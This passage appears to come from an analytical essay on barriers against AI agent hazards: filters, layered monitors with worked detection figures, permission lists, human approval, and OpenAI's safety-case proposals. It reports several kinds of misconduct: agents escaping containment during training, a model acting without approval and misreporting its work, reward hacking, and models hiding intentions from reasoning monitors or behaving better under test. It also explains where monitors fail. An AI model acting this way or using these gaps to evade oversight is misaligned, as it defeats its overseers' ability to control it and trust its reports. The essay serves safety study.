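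Isolation, the barrier that guards against the most clearly defined hazard, also has to be loosened when the model is put to use. An assistant needs access to someone's email to answer it, for example. OpenAI says it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and other controls once a model has wider access.

### Filters and monitors

A filter on inputs and outputs blocks harmful requests or answers. The hazard is hard to specify because the same question about a software weakness may come from a criminal or from the engineer who has to repair it. Refusing to answer is usually a safe state, but not if the user needs the information in an emergency.

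Protections built into the model have a poor record. Bloomfield and Rushby cite studies by the UK's AI Safety Institute that found the safeguards on language models largely ineffective. They also note that adapting a model to a new purpose can accidentally weaken its protections. Protections can also have unwanted effects, as in Google's Gemini image generator, where they distorted the pictures and drew widespread ridicule.

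For agents, developers add monitors that examine a series of actions. OpenAI greatly expanded its own monitors after July. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a design with four layers. For much of the work, simple classifiers first check for suspicious patterns inside the model. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible, which causes more false alarms. Another AI model then reviews the flagged cases, and an investigating agent studies the most serious ones. The most sensitive work, including frontier reinforcement learning, skips the classifiers and goes straight to the reviewing model.

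Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. The first layer flags all ten, plus 1 percent of the harmless actions. Each later layer keeps 95 percent of the real dangers. The reviewer dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms it receives, and the investigator 90 percent:

| Layer | Dangerous actions still flagged | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | 10 | 10,000 |
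| Reviewer | 9.5 | 100 |
| Investigator | 9.0 | 10 |

The later layers reduce the alerts from 10,000 a day, which is too many for staff to handle, to a manageable 19. With these layers, the system misses one dangerous action in ten. Without them, staff would probably miss far more, because only about one alert in 1,000 would be real.

OpenAI also reviews a random 5 percent of the activity that the first screen does not flag. The sample catches a missed dangerous action only one time in 20, so it adds little protection and is more useful for measuring how well the screen works. If the screen missed 59 dangerous actions, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and a correct review would then reveal that the screen was failing.

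The published test results are encouraging but few. OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, it flagged the real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

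Even if the two successes had come from random demands, they would show with 99 percent confidence only that the PFD is at most 0.9. The July replay is even weaker evidence, because OpenAI built the expanded system in response to that incident. Neither detection time shows how often the system misses an escape or raises a false alarm.

A monitor also has to act in time. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. Staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. A control introduced later can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, IT之家 reports. The process from detection to halt could still take about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, but not against an agent that could do irreversible damage within minutes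 of escaping.

Pausing automatically would be faster, but every false alarm would stop work. Monitoring is expensive even without such stops. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it monitored.

Another weakness is that some of the evidence comes from the system being contained. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI notes that a model is harder to monitor if it leaves such intentions out of its reasoning. A monitor that relies on this reasoning resembles a pressure trip that takes its readings from the controller it is supposed to guard against. Checking the model's actions through independent records avoids this problem, but may detect a danger only after it has begun. If the reviewer is a similar AI model, it may also share the agent's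 blind spots, just as some of the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs.

### Permissions and human approval

The simplest limit on an agent is a list of what it may do. The agent might be free to read any document but need a person's approval to delete files, spend money or send messages outside the company. The hazards of such actions are easy to specify, and waiting for approval is usually safe. A permission list does not help when each step looks harmless and only the combination does damage. It also provides no way to tell whether an approved message is true.

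The limit must be outside the agent, because an agent that decides when to ask for permission controls the barrier. OpenAI chose not to release one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model would go ahead with tasks without asking the user, and was not always honest about what it had done. An instruction to ask first might not have worked with such a model, but a payment system that rejects any transfer a person hasn't approved still would have.

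OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unexpected behaviour earlier in the year, when staff used a model trained for long tasks. The company's existing tests had not covered these failures. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring and gave users more visibility and control. It observed that persistence gives a model more opportunities for unwanted actions. In a barrier argument, longer tasks can therefore raise the demand rate even if the model is no worse at each step.

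Human approval has its own failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. They can also misread a situation even with the right information in front of them. In the Kegworth air crash of 1989, which killed 47 people, the pilots shut down the wrong engine although several instruments correctly indicated the other one. They did so because they knew an earlier model of the aircraft, in which smoke in the cabin would have pointed to the engine they shut down.

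The number of requests a reviewer must judge also matters. Suppose an agent requests approval 200 times a day, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. If a hurried reviewer approves half the dangerous ones, harm occurs about every 100 days. If the permission list lets safe kinds of action through automatically, so that the reviewer sees only five requests a day, the reviewer has more time for each and might approve only one dangerous request in 20. Harm would then occur about every 1,000 days. This estimate holds only if the list never lets a dangerous action through. It also treats requests as random, which they are not if the agent is looking for a gap in the list.

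### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called the safety case an aspiration because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

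The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three technical parts, each of which corresponds to something in a barrier argument:

| Part | Main measures | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Remove flawed training tasks, penalise reward hacking, track whether models recognise tests | A lower demand rate |
| Containment | Strengthen sandboxes and the systems around them, and attack them with models from the same training run | Isolation that the model cannot get past |
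| Monitoring | Watch agents live, alert a person and pause the run automatically | A second barrier if isolation fails |

Tracking whether models recognise tests is important for every other piece of evidence. If a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, a good result no longer predicts its behaviour in use, and running more tests won't correct the error. The guidelines also call for automated graders that cannot see a model's reasoning, because a grader that punished suspicious reasoning could teach the model to hide it, which would weaken the monitor. Tamper-proof records of agents' actions serve the same purpose as the vessel's log of demands.

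The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases in older industries cover a system from development until after deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. To complete the argument, OpenAI would also need a tolerable frequency for each kind of harm and evidence that the layers do not fail together.

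### Outside assessors and proposed limits

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims, which thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

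The last claim supports the one before it. If monitors could not detect the reasoning behind an attempt, finding no attempts would be much weaker evidence that none had occurred. The assessors should therefore establish how well detection works before they count the months without a detected attempt as evidence.

thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, which was the access of an employee. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how any removal affects its conclusions.

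Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can control the risk at all. He considers a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must stop development if it cannot. He argues that this may stop development too late and that it overlooks dangers such as the theft of a company's research. OpenAI's proposal partly answers these objections because it applies during training, but it would not prevent the theft of new ideas.

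Westover's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors might then approve weak arguments and so legitimize dangerous work. One possible reply is that training should stop if a company cannot support its safety claims. That protects people only if whoever judges the case is independent and has the power to stop the work. At OpenAI, the decisions may go to an internal advisory group and to a safety committee of its foundation's board.

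OpenAI's leaders have since proposed restricting the contained part as well. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they called on 30 November for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. These limits could rise as safeguards improve. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

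Such a limit could keep the demands on a monitor within the range it can handle, as a 50-kilowatt heating element does for the vessel's trip. But a heater's power directly determines how fast the pressure can rise, whereas perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show by experiment how closely it tracks the model's ability to evade a monitor. Two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in that ability if only one had been trained to use tools.
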